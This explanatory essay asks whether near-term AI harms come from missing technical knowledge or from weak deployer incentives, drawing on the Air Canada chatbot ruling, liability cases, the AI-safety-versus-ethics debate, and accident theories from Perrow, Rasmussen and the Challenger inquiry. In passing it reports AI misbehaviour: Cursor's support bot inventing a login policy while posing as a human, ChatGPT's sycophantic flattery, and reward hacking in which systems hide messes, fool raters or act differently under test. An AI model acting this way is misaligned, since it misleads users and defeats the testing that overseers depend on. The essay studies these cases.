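# Missing technical knowledge or weak incentives for safety: what explains near-term harms from AI

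## What are the two explanations of harm from AI?

Near-term harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is the injury, loss or unfair treatment that people suffer from AI systems already in use. It excludes forecast catastrophes from systems that nobody has built yet. There are two competing explanations for most of this harm. The technical-knowledge explanation is that no one yet knows how to prevent it at acceptable cost, which makes research the obvious remedy. The institutional explanation is that the companies and public agencies that deploy AI gain too little from preventing it, which suggests remedies in law, competition and the way organizations run themselves.

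A small Canadian case lends itself to both, though less evenly than it first appears.

### A wrong answer about an air fare

On November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could claim the reduced rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline's policy ruled out bereavement rates for completed trips. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied well within the 90 days and got no refund. In February 2023, an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had supplied "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. The airline still refused to pay the difference, so Moffatt took the case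 to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Some observers took this for a typical fault of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model composes an answer from statistical patterns in a very large body of text. It doesn't check the answer against the facts unless an engineer adds a step for that, and its false sentences, which engineers call hallucinations, are as fluent as its true ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of experts, concluded that current techniques make such failures less frequent, but still too frequent for many high-stakes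 uses (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). On this view, Air Canada ran into a limit that every other company also faced.

That reading of this case is probably wrong. An Air Canada spokesperson described the chatbot as "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, and Moffatt used it less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots of that generation mostly returned prewritten answers. If this one did too, the most likely fault is that nobody had corrected its script to match the policy.

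The institutional explanation fits more easily. Air Canada had the right answer on its own website, one click away from the wrong one, and comparing the two required no new science. By not comparing them, the airline risked only a few hundred dollars for each misled passenger who noticed, complained and went as far as a tribunal, which most people presumably would not do. But the decision contains no evidence about how the airline tested or maintained the chatbot, so it doesn't show that anyone weighed those costs and chose to skip the check.

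Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, is a better example for the technical reading. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that in April 2025, Cursor users who kept getting logged out when they switched devices wrote to customer support. An email from "Sam" said this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was an AI support bot that had made up the policy, and users began canceling their subscriptions. Nobody could have found this error by proofreading a script. But the specialists Goldman quoted disagreed even about this case. Amr Awadallah, whose company Vectara sells tools against hallucination, treated such errors as a problem the industry must solve before AI agents can spread widely. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, thought that leaders could have avoided the mess if they had understood that AI makes mistakes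 and that users hate a machine posing as a human. Her point holds even if hallucination has no cure, because labeling Sam's emails as AI-generated required no research.

### Who builds, who deploys and who is to blame

An AI system's developer builds it, and its deployer puts it into use. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of incidents from the public AI Incident Database, gives the example of an insurance company that offers its customers a chatbot that OpenAI built on its GPT-5 model. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the customers are the users. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and deployer.

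A deployment environment is the metrics, competition, law, ownership and internal rules under which a deployer releases and runs a system. Air Canada's included a tribunal that could make it pay about eight hundred dollars for a bad answer. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of a harm. Filters and human reviewers are safeguards, and so is a decision to delay or withhold a release.

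Both explanations are about what causes harm, meaning what would have had to be different for it not to happen. Rivers had to decide about blame, which depends on who owed the victim something better. He could do that without knowing how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never told him. It was enough for him to note that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A finding of liability is therefore weaker evidence about what caused a harm than it appears to be.

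A company can be liable for an error that it did not know how to prevent. In June 2026 a Munich court ruled that Google is liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries it generates for search users, because they are Google's own words (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). Google responded that most summaries are accurate and that the case concerns isolated errors (TechCentral, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, 2026). That may well be true, but it is much more relevant to whether anyone could have prevented the errors than to who should pay for them.

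Weak incentives can also cause harm for which a company is not legally at fault. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer whom National Magazine interviewed about the Air Canada case, asked whether a company that had followed established standards would escape a finding of negligence. If so, a company could be blameless in law after meeting standards that are low because no company gains from higher ones. When the developer and deployer are separate, each can also blame the other. Kirsten Thompson, another lawyer in the same article, compared them to a staffing agency that complains of bad training and an employer that complains of a bad temp.

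The institutional explanation doesn't require anyone to intend harm. A manager can let wrong answers continue without wishing anyone harm if the manager never hears about them and the company loses nothing from them. Hoffmann described intention as a spectrum, from consequences that nobody could have foreseen, through negligence and reckless disregard, to deliberate injury, and added that outsiders rarely see enough of a company's decisions to place a case on that spectrum.

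### Kinds of near-term harm

False information is the kind that Moffatt suffered. It usually costs money or time, and sometimes reputation, as it did for the Munich publishers.

Discrimination is harder to see in any single case. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. According to Hoffmann, it found that the program wrongly labeled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Judges used the scores when setting bail and sentences. One judge admitted, after a defendant's sentence was shortened on appeal, that he had given a harsher sentence because of the score.

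A chatbot that agrees too readily can cause psychological harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that such behavior raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues reported that a small share of these users show patterns of increased loneliness and less social engagement. These harms build up gradually, and archives of separate incidents tend to miss them.

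A fourth kind of harm is sexual images of real people made without their consent, and the victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. An app built to undress people in photographs is working as its developer intended, so missing knowledge cannot explain what it does, and the useful question is why running one is profitable. Missing knowledge could be part of the explanation when someone makes such images with a general image generator, because its developer may have tried to block these requests and failed.

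Police sometimes arrest the wrong person because they act on a false match from facial recognition software. Hoffmann counted at least eleven such incidents in the database. The false match is a technical error, but it leads to an arrest only if an officer treats it as grounds for one, and what officers may do with a match depends on rules and supervision.

Road injuries have a similar mixture of causes. Driver-assistance systems steer and brake while a human supervises, but people are bad at watching for long stretches. The American road-safety regulator found many crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. The regulator attributed drivers' inattention at least partly to the manufacturers' design choices.

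### How developers train and test a chatbot

Several of the disputed cases depend on how a company makes a chatbot and decides that it is ready. The developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it a broad knowledge of language and facts. To shape how the model answers, the developer then trains it on examples of good answers. Next, the developer has the model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

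Part of the score comes from human judgments of answers, which developers collect, and it can also include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's criteria include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. These criteria can conflict because people often like to hear that they are right. If training gives much weight to users' approval, a model may learn to flatter them at the expense of the truth or their own interests, which researchers call sycophancy.

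Developers test a model before releasing it. According to OpenAI's May 2025 description of its process, staff run the model through fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and experienced employees talk with it to see whether anything feels wrong. Safety evaluations check how it responds to malicious users and to questions about topics such as suicide. For the most advanced models, people inside and outside the company also act as attackers and try to provoke harmful behavior, a practice called red teaming. Finally, the company gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings and usage with those for the old version.

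A dangerous product can be released despite testing for more than one reason. The tests may miss the danger. Bengio and colleagues described an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in real use. Or the tests may detect the danger, but the company may not treat the results as grounds for stopping the launch. OpenAI said that its evaluations of hallucination and deception had served more to track progress than to block a release, and it promised to change that. The evaluation gap is a problem of knowledge, but the company chooses which results can stop a launch, and it does so under whatever commercial pressure it faces at the time. A missing test could fit either explanation, since perhaps no one knew how to write it or no one had a reason to.

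### Strong and moderate forms

The strong technical-knowledge explanation is that nearly all near-term harms from AI happen because no one knows how to prevent them at acceptable cost. The moderate version is that this is true of most harms, and the rest may well come from carelessness or greed. The strong institutional explanation is that nearly all near-term harms happen because deployers gain too little from preventing them. The moderate version is that this is true of most harms, but some could have happened under any incentives.

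If Air Canada's chatbot did run on a script, it counts against the strong technical-knowledge explanation. Hallucination is hard for the strong institutional explanation to account for, because a company whose chatbot invents facts can lose customers, as Anysphere did, and would presumably pay a good deal for a cure. The moderate forms are harder to refute because testing them requires counting harms, and the result depends on whether one counts incidents or suffering. A thousand wrong fares may matter less than one wrongful arrest, so an explanation could cover most incidents but miss most of the suffering. If each harm has a single main cause, the two moderate forms cannot both be true, but both could be false, for instance if deliberate abuse accounts for a large enough share of harms.

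The words "at acceptable cost" matter because, in a literal sense, a safeguard always exists. For example, a deployer can prevent a chatbot from misleading anyone by keeping it switched off. The two sides disagree about how much safeguards cost, and in particular how often a safeguard would have cost less than the harm it prevented but more than the deployer stood to lose from that harm.

One can accept parts of both explanations without deciding how much harm each accounts for. Bengio and colleagues listed technical difficulties, such as the poor understanding of models' inner workings, alongside institutional ones, such as competitive pressure to put speed before risk management. Similarly, Hoffmann argued that when systems fail even though people use them as instructed, either the existing methods of testing and managing risk are not effective enough, or developers and deployers do not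 apply them sufficiently, or both.

The proportions matter for policy, however. A government that accepted the technical-knowledge explanation would fund research, for example into why models fabricate and into tests that predict behavior in real use. One that accepted the institutional explanation would make deployers lose more when people get hurt, through liability, compulsory testing or outside audits. Hoffmann argued that developers and deployers are much less likely to pay for expensive measures, such as testing in real-world conditions before release, unless the law requires them. She also thought some failures would probably remain even under strong regulation and rigorous standards.

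Mistaking one cause for the other would lead to the wrong remedy. If missing knowledge is the main cause, heavier liability makes companies pay for errors they cannot fix, and some will withdraw products that do more good than harm. If weak incentives are the main cause, more research adds to the safeguards that deployers already leave unused.

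## Who holds each explanation, and what do they argue?

Hardly anyone explicitly defends the strong technical-knowledge explanation of near-term harm. The researchers who come closest work in a field called AI safety, and many of them worry mainly about future systems that could escape human control. Readers have to infer their view of present harms from their arguments about that larger risk. The institutional explanation has more outspoken defenders. Many work in AI ethics, a neighboring field that studies discrimination, accountability and other effects of systems already in use, though several of the sharpest are computer scientists.

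### The argument from missing knowledge

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the technical agenda its classic form. It set out five research problems about accidents, which it defined as cases where a designer had some task in mind but the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. The designer has to turn an intention into an objective function, a numerical score that the system learns to maximize. The system then learns from limited data under limited human checking. Even an honest and careful designer can make a mistake at each of these steps.

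"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot's score rewards only quick cleaning, it may knock over a vase (a negative side effect). If the score rewards an absence of visible messes, the robot may cover them up or disable its own vision (reward hacking). People don't have time to check every judgment it makes, such as whether a stray object is a candy wrapper or somebody's phone (scalable oversight). While it learns, the robot may try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

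Sycophancy fits this scheme well, because the score measures users' approval as a proxy for helpfulness. Other near-term harms fit less well. Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects, but treated these as separate subjects. Their definition of an accident also assumes that the designer's goal was harmless.

Later writers put more weight on testing. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, challenged the assumption that a company can build a system, test it and safely release it if it passes. This works only if behavior in the test predicts behavior afterwards, and Korzekwa collected cases in which it did not. An image classifier scored extremely well because it had learned to tell the images apart by how quickly two databases delivered them. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between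 the object and the camera, so the people rating it thought it had succeeded. In a simulation of evolution, digital organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating there, which hid how fast they replicated elsewhere. More of the same tests would not have exposed any of these faults.

Korzekwa was writing about advanced AI, and these anecdotes come from laboratories. A hospital case shows the difficulty closer to present harm. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. It relied partly on whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which physicians do once they suspect sepsis. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who mostly favor institutional remedies,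 recount the case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that such errors are hard to catch in complex models and that auditing methods are not yet good enough. Even so, use in real hospitals did reveal the fault, and Epic could presumably have learned of it earlier by paying for a hospital trial before anyone relied on the tool.

The argument about testing still applies, since the "evaluation gap" that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026 is the same problem in newer systems. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* opens with the thesis that safety "will not be solved on its own," which is a reason to fund research specifically on safety. But the essay is about technical means of preventing large-scale harm, as is typical of writing on this side. People who favor the technical explanation have a good argument that a company can test in good faith and still release something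 dangerous. They have said much less about how often this happened in cases where a chatbot or a driver-assistance system hurt somebody.

### The argument from weak incentives

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) responded to the 2016 agenda by matching three of its five problems with real cases. For safe exploration, they used the fatal crashes of an Uber test car and a Tesla on Autopilot. In both, the software failed to recognize what was in front of the car. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, looked for causes beyond the software. It blamed an inadequate safety culture at Uber, where managers had the means to review how their safety drivers behaved but "rarely did so." Tesla's method of checking that drivers were paying attention did not keep them engaged.

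Better software would also have prevented both deaths, so the technical failures were real causes. But Raji and Dobbe argued that everyone expected these failures. The companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, so safety depended on the measures around the software. Raji and Dobbe concluded that investigators hardly ever blame such failures on a technical malfunction. They based this on a handful of cases they picked themselves, which is weak evidence for so broad a claim.

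Much of the technical safety field studies alignment, meaning how to make an AI system serve the goals and intentions of its operators. In March 2025, Stephen Casper, who works on technical safety himself, argued that alignment is enough for safety only if no disaster comes from the combined effects of many systems and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubted both conditions. Drawing on the history of conflict and engineering disasters, he also argued that a future AI catastrophe is very unlikely to come from the choices of people who were following what was then considered best safety practice. His main example was nuclear technology. Reactors and bombs very reliably do what their users want, and the remaining danger of nuclear war is institutional.

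One can usefully ask the same question about a wrongful arrest or a misleading chatbot. But "best practice" can mean either the safest method that anyone knew or the usual standard in the industry, which may be lax. People may also depart from best practice all the time without consequence, in which case finding a departure behind a disaster proves little. Earlier researchers on technological accidents disagreed about this.

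Steven Byrnes, a researcher in technical alignment, replied that Casper was attacking a view few people hold. Practically every alignment researcher he could think of also talked about governance and competitive races. He thought solving the technical problem was necessary for safety but nowhere near sufficient. In a further reply, his side accepted that the chance Casper asked about was low, but denied that it mattered in the way Casper supposed. They compared the problem to virology, where some laboratories study dangerous viruses under weak precautions. Inventing BSL-4, the strictest standard of containment, was still worthwhile because nobody can demand that a laboratory use a method that doesn't exist. On this view, some people should invent safe methods and make them cheap, while others press for their use.

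Casper agreed that such methods should exist. He objected that the leading companies and their allies gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified, and that progress in alignment also speeds up AI development and makes misuse more dangerous. His main disagreement with Byrnes was that he thought we are more likely than not "already sufficiently good at" alignment. If that is right, the methods Byrnes wants people to invent mostly exist already. Another commenter expected far more capable AI to solve most coordination problems anyway, but that would do little for people whom today's systems harm before then.

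Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, drew the boundary differently in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 post on his blog. He classes mixing up facts and falling for stupid tricks as technological problems, and credits the large developers with real progress on these because they made them a priority. He considers sycophancy and unwarranted confidence technological problems too, but says developers have not prioritized them because users like flattery and an appearance of competence. He treats questions such as who benefits from AI, or who pays for its energy, as matters of incentive from the start. For example, an AI assistant could give each doctor more time with patients, or the same software could let a medical practice give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four.

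This claim is more interesting than the claim that companies ignore known remedies, because it makes technical knowledge partly a result of what companies want to know. But the evidence for it is thin. Progress would be uneven if developers neglected sycophancy, but also if sycophancy were harder to fix than the faults they did reduce, and the essay offers no way to tell which is true. It does cite Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built without a profit motive. If public ownership leads developers to make different choices, the difference should eventually be visible in such a model.

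### Where a safeguard can work

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more technical objection to technical remedies in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful content is behind the link, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. A developer could therefore stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Filters that scan incoming mail can inspect the link, so they can detect phishing when the model cannot.

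The argument supports the institutional explanation less than its supporters may think. It shows that research on models will not stop this kind of misuse, but it doesn't show that anyone has neglected a better safeguard out of self-interest. Email providers, for example, have spent two decades improving their filters. Narayanan and Kapoor were also writing mainly about misuse. They allowed that studying models makes sense when the worry is that people rely on flawed legal or medical advice, which is much closer to what happened to Jake Moffatt. They also made an exception for sexual images of children, since no context makes those acceptable. Intimate images of adults are different, because a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Many developers solve this by blocking all nudity, a trade-off that Narayanan and Kapoor thought worthwhile.

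The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought they had made important points and some mistakes. He argued that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the surrounding product or the setting in which people use it, and he found blanket statements against either unhelpful. Because Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions, the two positions differ mostly in emphasis. Both require judging case by case whether a safeguard was available and where.

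### Five safeguards that are supposed to be available

An unsigned working paper from 2026 states the institutional hypothesis more directly than any of these writers. It argues that near-term harms often happen because companies deploy AI under conditions that reward safer behavior too little. It lists five safeguards as feasible but underused: source citations, confidence indicators, staged autonomy (an agent shows what it plans to do and waits for approval), audit trails, and refusals of high-risk requests. A company might dislike these safeguards because citations clutter an answer, approvals slow the user down, records can be used in a lawsuit, and a chatbot that refuses or admits doubt seems less capable than its rival.

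By late 2026, the list is partly out of date. Chatbots that search the web routinely link to their sources. Many coding agents ask permission before running a command, though users can often turn this off. The leading chatbots refuse many dangerous requests, but not consistently. Developers keep extensive records, and business customers can often get their own, but members of the public who are harmed can seldom get them easily. Only confidence indicators remain clearly rare in consumer products, and Schneier on Security still listed unjustified confidence among the faults of popular models in August 2026.

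The spread of these measures is evidence against any claim that companies never adopt safeguards that are a burden to them. But companies may have adopted these measures because they help attract and keep customers. Links make a chatbot more useful for research, and a programmer whose agent deletes the wrong files will look for another agent.

Some safeguards described as feasible also have unsolved problems. A confidence indicator helps only if the confidence is roughly justified, and researchers are still working on getting models to recognize when they are likely to be wrong. A misleading indicator could be worse than none. Refusals face the difficulty with phishing emails. A citation may not keep users from being misled either. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page that contradicted it, and Moffatt was still misled. For each safeguard, one would need to know how much harm it prevents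 in practice as well as whether engineers can build it.

Some writers would rather not divide harms between the two explanations. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats incentives as something to look for in every risk, not as the mark of a separate class of risks. To prevent avalanches, one can try to stop each careless hiker or look at how steep the trails are, but it would be odd to ask what share of avalanches are caused by steepness. One of the writers added in a later comment that harm can come from ill intent, incompetence or incentives, and often from a mixture of all three. This is a serious problem for the moderate forms of both explanations, because they depend on counting the harms due to each cause. It is less of a problem for someone choosing between remedies, who can still ask which change would have prevented more harm.

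### Training, employers and money

Casper attributed the technical side's preferences partly to education. He wrote that the AI safety community consists overwhelmingly of technical people who learned to solve well-posed technical problems, so they look for problems of that kind. Career advice has also pushed people toward technical work. According to Reboot, a publication about technology, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours named technical alignment research as the highest-impact career path. 80,000 Hours belongs to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied much of the money for AI safety. The reply that continued Byrnes's argument disputed this account. Its guess was that by 2025 80,000 Hours was steering about as many people into governance and outreach as into technical work, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,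 one of the oldest alignment groups, had given up technical research for governance.

AI companies have their own reasons to prefer a technical explanation. Two of the six people who wrote the 2016 agenda, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped found one such company, Anthropic. Casper thought it convenient for these companies that the research they call necessary for safety could also bring them enormous wealth and power. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it would be convenient if safety were a property of models, because a company could then establish before release whether its model was safe, researchers could use the methods they already have, and courts could hold the company liable only when its guarantee failed. They also explained why a company might avoid certain tests. It benefits from finding a dangerous answer that it can train the model not to give, but if it finds a misuse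 that it cannot prevent, it has to admit that it released the model knowing of the risk.

None of this makes the technical explanation false, and the motives of people who blame incentives can be questioned too. Raji and Dobbe wrote their reply at the AI Now Institute, a research center that studies the social consequences of AI. Lawyers and social scientists learn to look for causes in rules and organizations, and their expertise is more valuable if that is where the causes lie. Schneier's essay ends by recommending higher taxes on profits, stronger antitrust enforcement and wider duties for corporations. Many readers will favor or oppose these policies for reasons unrelated to AI, and may accept or reject his explanation depending on whether they like the policies.

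The two communities keep somewhat apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than a tenth of the selected papers matched both safety and ethics keywords. They then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers. In 83.1 percent of collaborations, both authors were on the same side, well above the share when the labels were shuffled at random. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5 percent expected by chance.

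The 83.1 percent figure needs some care, because 51 percent of those 4,564 authors were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also reported that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' stayed within the group. These figures match the 83.1 percent exactly if the calculation used only two groups, so it probably either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If it left them out, the 83.1 percent describes less than half of the researchers in the network. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the communities, but the figure was still 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from the general shape of the network.

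Co-authorship is also not direct evidence of what anyone believes causes harm. Someone who measures bias in training data counts as an ethics researcher but may think the remedy is better data, and a safety researcher may work full-time on how to regulate companies. According to Roytburg and Miller, though, the two groups do tend to diagnose failures differently. Safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame the social arrangements that a system reproduces. Critics of safety research say that talk of remote catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is hurting now. Engineers respond that a call for justice or inclusion gives them nothing definite to build.

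## What did studies of earlier technological accidents find?

Casper's claim that disasters rarely come from people following best practice is part of an older debate. According to Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), engineers did nearly all the research on why technologies fail until the late 1970s. Sociologists then began to examine the organizations involved, and came to disagree about whether even a perfectly run organization could prevent every accident. They studied aircraft, spacecraft and reactors, and asked whether anyone could have known better and, if so, why nobody acted on that knowledge, which is close to the question about AI.

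### Warnings that build up

The British sociologist Barry Turner based the theory in his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters* on public inquiries into three major disasters, all of which had been developing for years. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective article on his work, lists the stages he described. An organization starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and with precautions based on those beliefs. During what Turner called the incubation period, people overlook or misread events that contradict the beliefs. Eventually another event combines with the accumulated faults and exposes a gap in defenses that everyone had thought secure. The disaster follows, then the rescue, and finally the organization revises its beliefs. Turner considered the last error before a disaster relatively unimportant, because many other things already had to be wrong for it to cause one.

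Turner also tried to explain why people miss warning signs. They may concentrate on one problem and overlook a worse one, or dismiss complaints because outsiders made them. Information gets lost in complicated situations. Precautions go out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. He added that powerful groups can decide which hazards an organization officially recognizes.

On this account, the scientific knowledge needed to prevent a disaster usually already exists. The people involved mostly fail to recognize warnings, rather than profiting from ignoring them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow later pointed out that accident investigators examine systems that failed, but not systems with the same characteristics that haven't failed. If safe organizations also have many neglected complaints and outdated rules, finding these after a disaster proves little about what caused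 it.

### Small failures that interact

Perrow's theory came from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow recounts in *Normal Accidents* that much of the radioactive core melted and the plant came close to a disastrous release of radioactivity. In Downer's retelling, the trouble began when moisture from a blocked water filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water into the cooling system. The backup valves that should have taken over were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the indicator light that would have alerted the operators. A relief valve then malfunctioned, while its own light showed that it had worked. The operators could not work out the reactor's state until it was too late.

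Every large plant has faults like these stuck valves and obscured lights, and no operator could afford to eliminate them all. Perrow argued that in a system with a huge number of interacting parts, some disastrous combination of faults will eventually occur, even though each combination is extremely unlikely.

Complexity and tight coupling both make a system more dangerous. A system is complex, in Perrow's sense, if its parts interact in ways people don't expect or can't see. It is tightly coupled if one event leads to the next so quickly and automatically that nobody has time to intervene. An assembly line is tightly coupled, because one stoppage halts everything, but it is simple enough for anyone to see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so the physics department would keep running if the sociology department collapsed. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

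Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not common. Better management cannot prevent a normal accident, because nobody can tell the fatal faults from thousands of harmless ones beforehand. Engineers also learn little from such an accident. If a valve stuck, for example, they learn nothing new about valves. Downer observed that the only sure defense is not to build some systems at all. In the dispute about AI, a normal accident would count as a harm that nobody knows how to prevent, but more research would not prevent it.

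Perrow wrote that most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that someone could have prevented, and that a "substantial minority" came from unexpected interactions. He excluded Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl from that minority. He later attributed the vast majority of disasters to organizational and, ultimately, sociocultural factors. The second edition of Turner's book, which Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death, criticized Perrow's concepts of complexity and coupling as hard to use in practice and probably not independent of each other. Without a way to measure them, an analyst can too easily call an accident normal after it has happened.

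### Pressure toward the limit of safe work

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who had spent decades on industrial safety, thought that looking for errors was the wrong way to explain accidents. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) proposes a model of how ordinary work drifts into danger. People have some freedom in how they do any job, within three limits: the business must not go bankrupt, the workload must remain bearable, and the work must stay safe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy and workers save effort to keep the workload bearable, and both push the work toward the limit of safety. People also vary their methods somewhat randomly from day to day, and sooner or later someone crosses that limit.

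Extra layers of protection don't stop the drift, because someone can weaken one defense without any visible effect while the others still hold. How much risk one person can safely take depends on what people in other departments have already done. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, passenger managers allowed too many passengers aboard, and operations managers put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to save money or time in one part of the business, and none could see how much the others had already reduced the safety margin.

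If this is right, removing the immediate cause of an accident achieves little, because another small variation would have set it off later. Rasmussen also observed that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules." After any accident, an investigator can therefore find somebody who broke a rule, so a broken rule is weak evidence of what caused the accident. Rasmussen expected people to use up any extra safety margin that designers gave them, and he thought safety campaigns worked only as long as they kept up the pressure. He preferred to show people where the limit of safe operation lies and let them practice working near it.

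Rasmussen's theory is the closest of these to the institutional explanation, since cost pressure drives the whole process. But the managers in his model lack knowledge as well as motivation. They cannot see the danger that they and their colleagues are jointly creating, so they don't compare the price of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Rasmussen supported the model with court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. All four were disasters, so Perrow's complaint about looking only at failures applies here too.

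### Challenger: known damage and accepted risk

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, where rubber O-rings were supposed to form a seal. Engineers had seen damage in the boosters after earlier flights. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the unusual cold that was forecast, but NASA launched anyway.

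Most people came to accept an explanation of the Challenger accident based on the findings of the presidential commission that investigated it. According to this explanation, managers wanted to keep to the schedule because the shuttle program needed income from commercial satellites, so they disregarded the engineers and broke the rules about reporting safety concerns to their superiors. If this were true, Challenger would be an almost perfect example of people who knew about a danger and had too little reason to avoid it.

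The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents to trace decisions about the boosters back to 1977. In a later summary, *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she reported that the actions the commission had identified as violations conformed to NASA's rules. She judged that the disaster resulted from "mistake, not misconduct."

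The mistake took years to develop. The shuttle's design was new and NASA meant to reuse the vehicle, so engineers expected some damage after every flight, although most flights caused none to the boosters. When booster damage appeared, the engineers first treated it as an increased risk. They then found what looked like a local cause, fixed it, and used tests and calculations to show that the boosters could tolerate damage of that size. The next few flights would cause no booster damage. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the limit they had already extended and extended it again. No single step looked reckless, and Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance, a phrase that writers on AI products have since borrowed.

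Several conditions at NASA kept the process going. Its engineers respected quantitative proof, and they had numbers showing the boosters worked, although they didn't fully understand why. Congress had accepted the shuttle on the promise of routine, economical flights, which discouraged long pauses for further tests. Following every procedure reassured the engineers that their judgment was sound. NASA had reviewers whose job was to find flaws, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers could question only what the engineers working on each part showed them.

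The evening before the launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone. The contractor's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry and faxed them without checking them together. NASA managers found errors and criticized the analysis more harshly than usual. The contractor's representatives then left the line to confer, and their managers overruled the engineers. When the contractor came back and recommended launching, nobody at the other sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at the other sites had expected the launch to be stopped. According to Vaughan, all but one of the contractor's engineers expected further damage but not a catastrophe, and the one who feared a catastrophe kept silent because he didn't think it was his place to speak.

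The engineers had the data to convince NASA, although they said afterwards that they had lacked it. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers charted temperature against booster damage for all the launches and found a clear connection between cold and damage. Making that chart required no new science, which counts against missing knowledge as an explanation, at least if that means knowledge that only research could supply.

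In Vaughan's account, incentives mattered, but mostly indirectly. Bargains that NASA's leaders had made with Congress created pressure to keep to the schedule, and this pressure shaped what seemed normal to the engineers. They did not knowingly trade safety for the schedule, because they believed the risk was acceptable. Vaughan concluded that the threat of punishment does little to deter people who think they are following the rules. She still wanted organizations to answer for the harm they do, but she also wanted regulators to visit often and to require leaders to match their goals to their resources.

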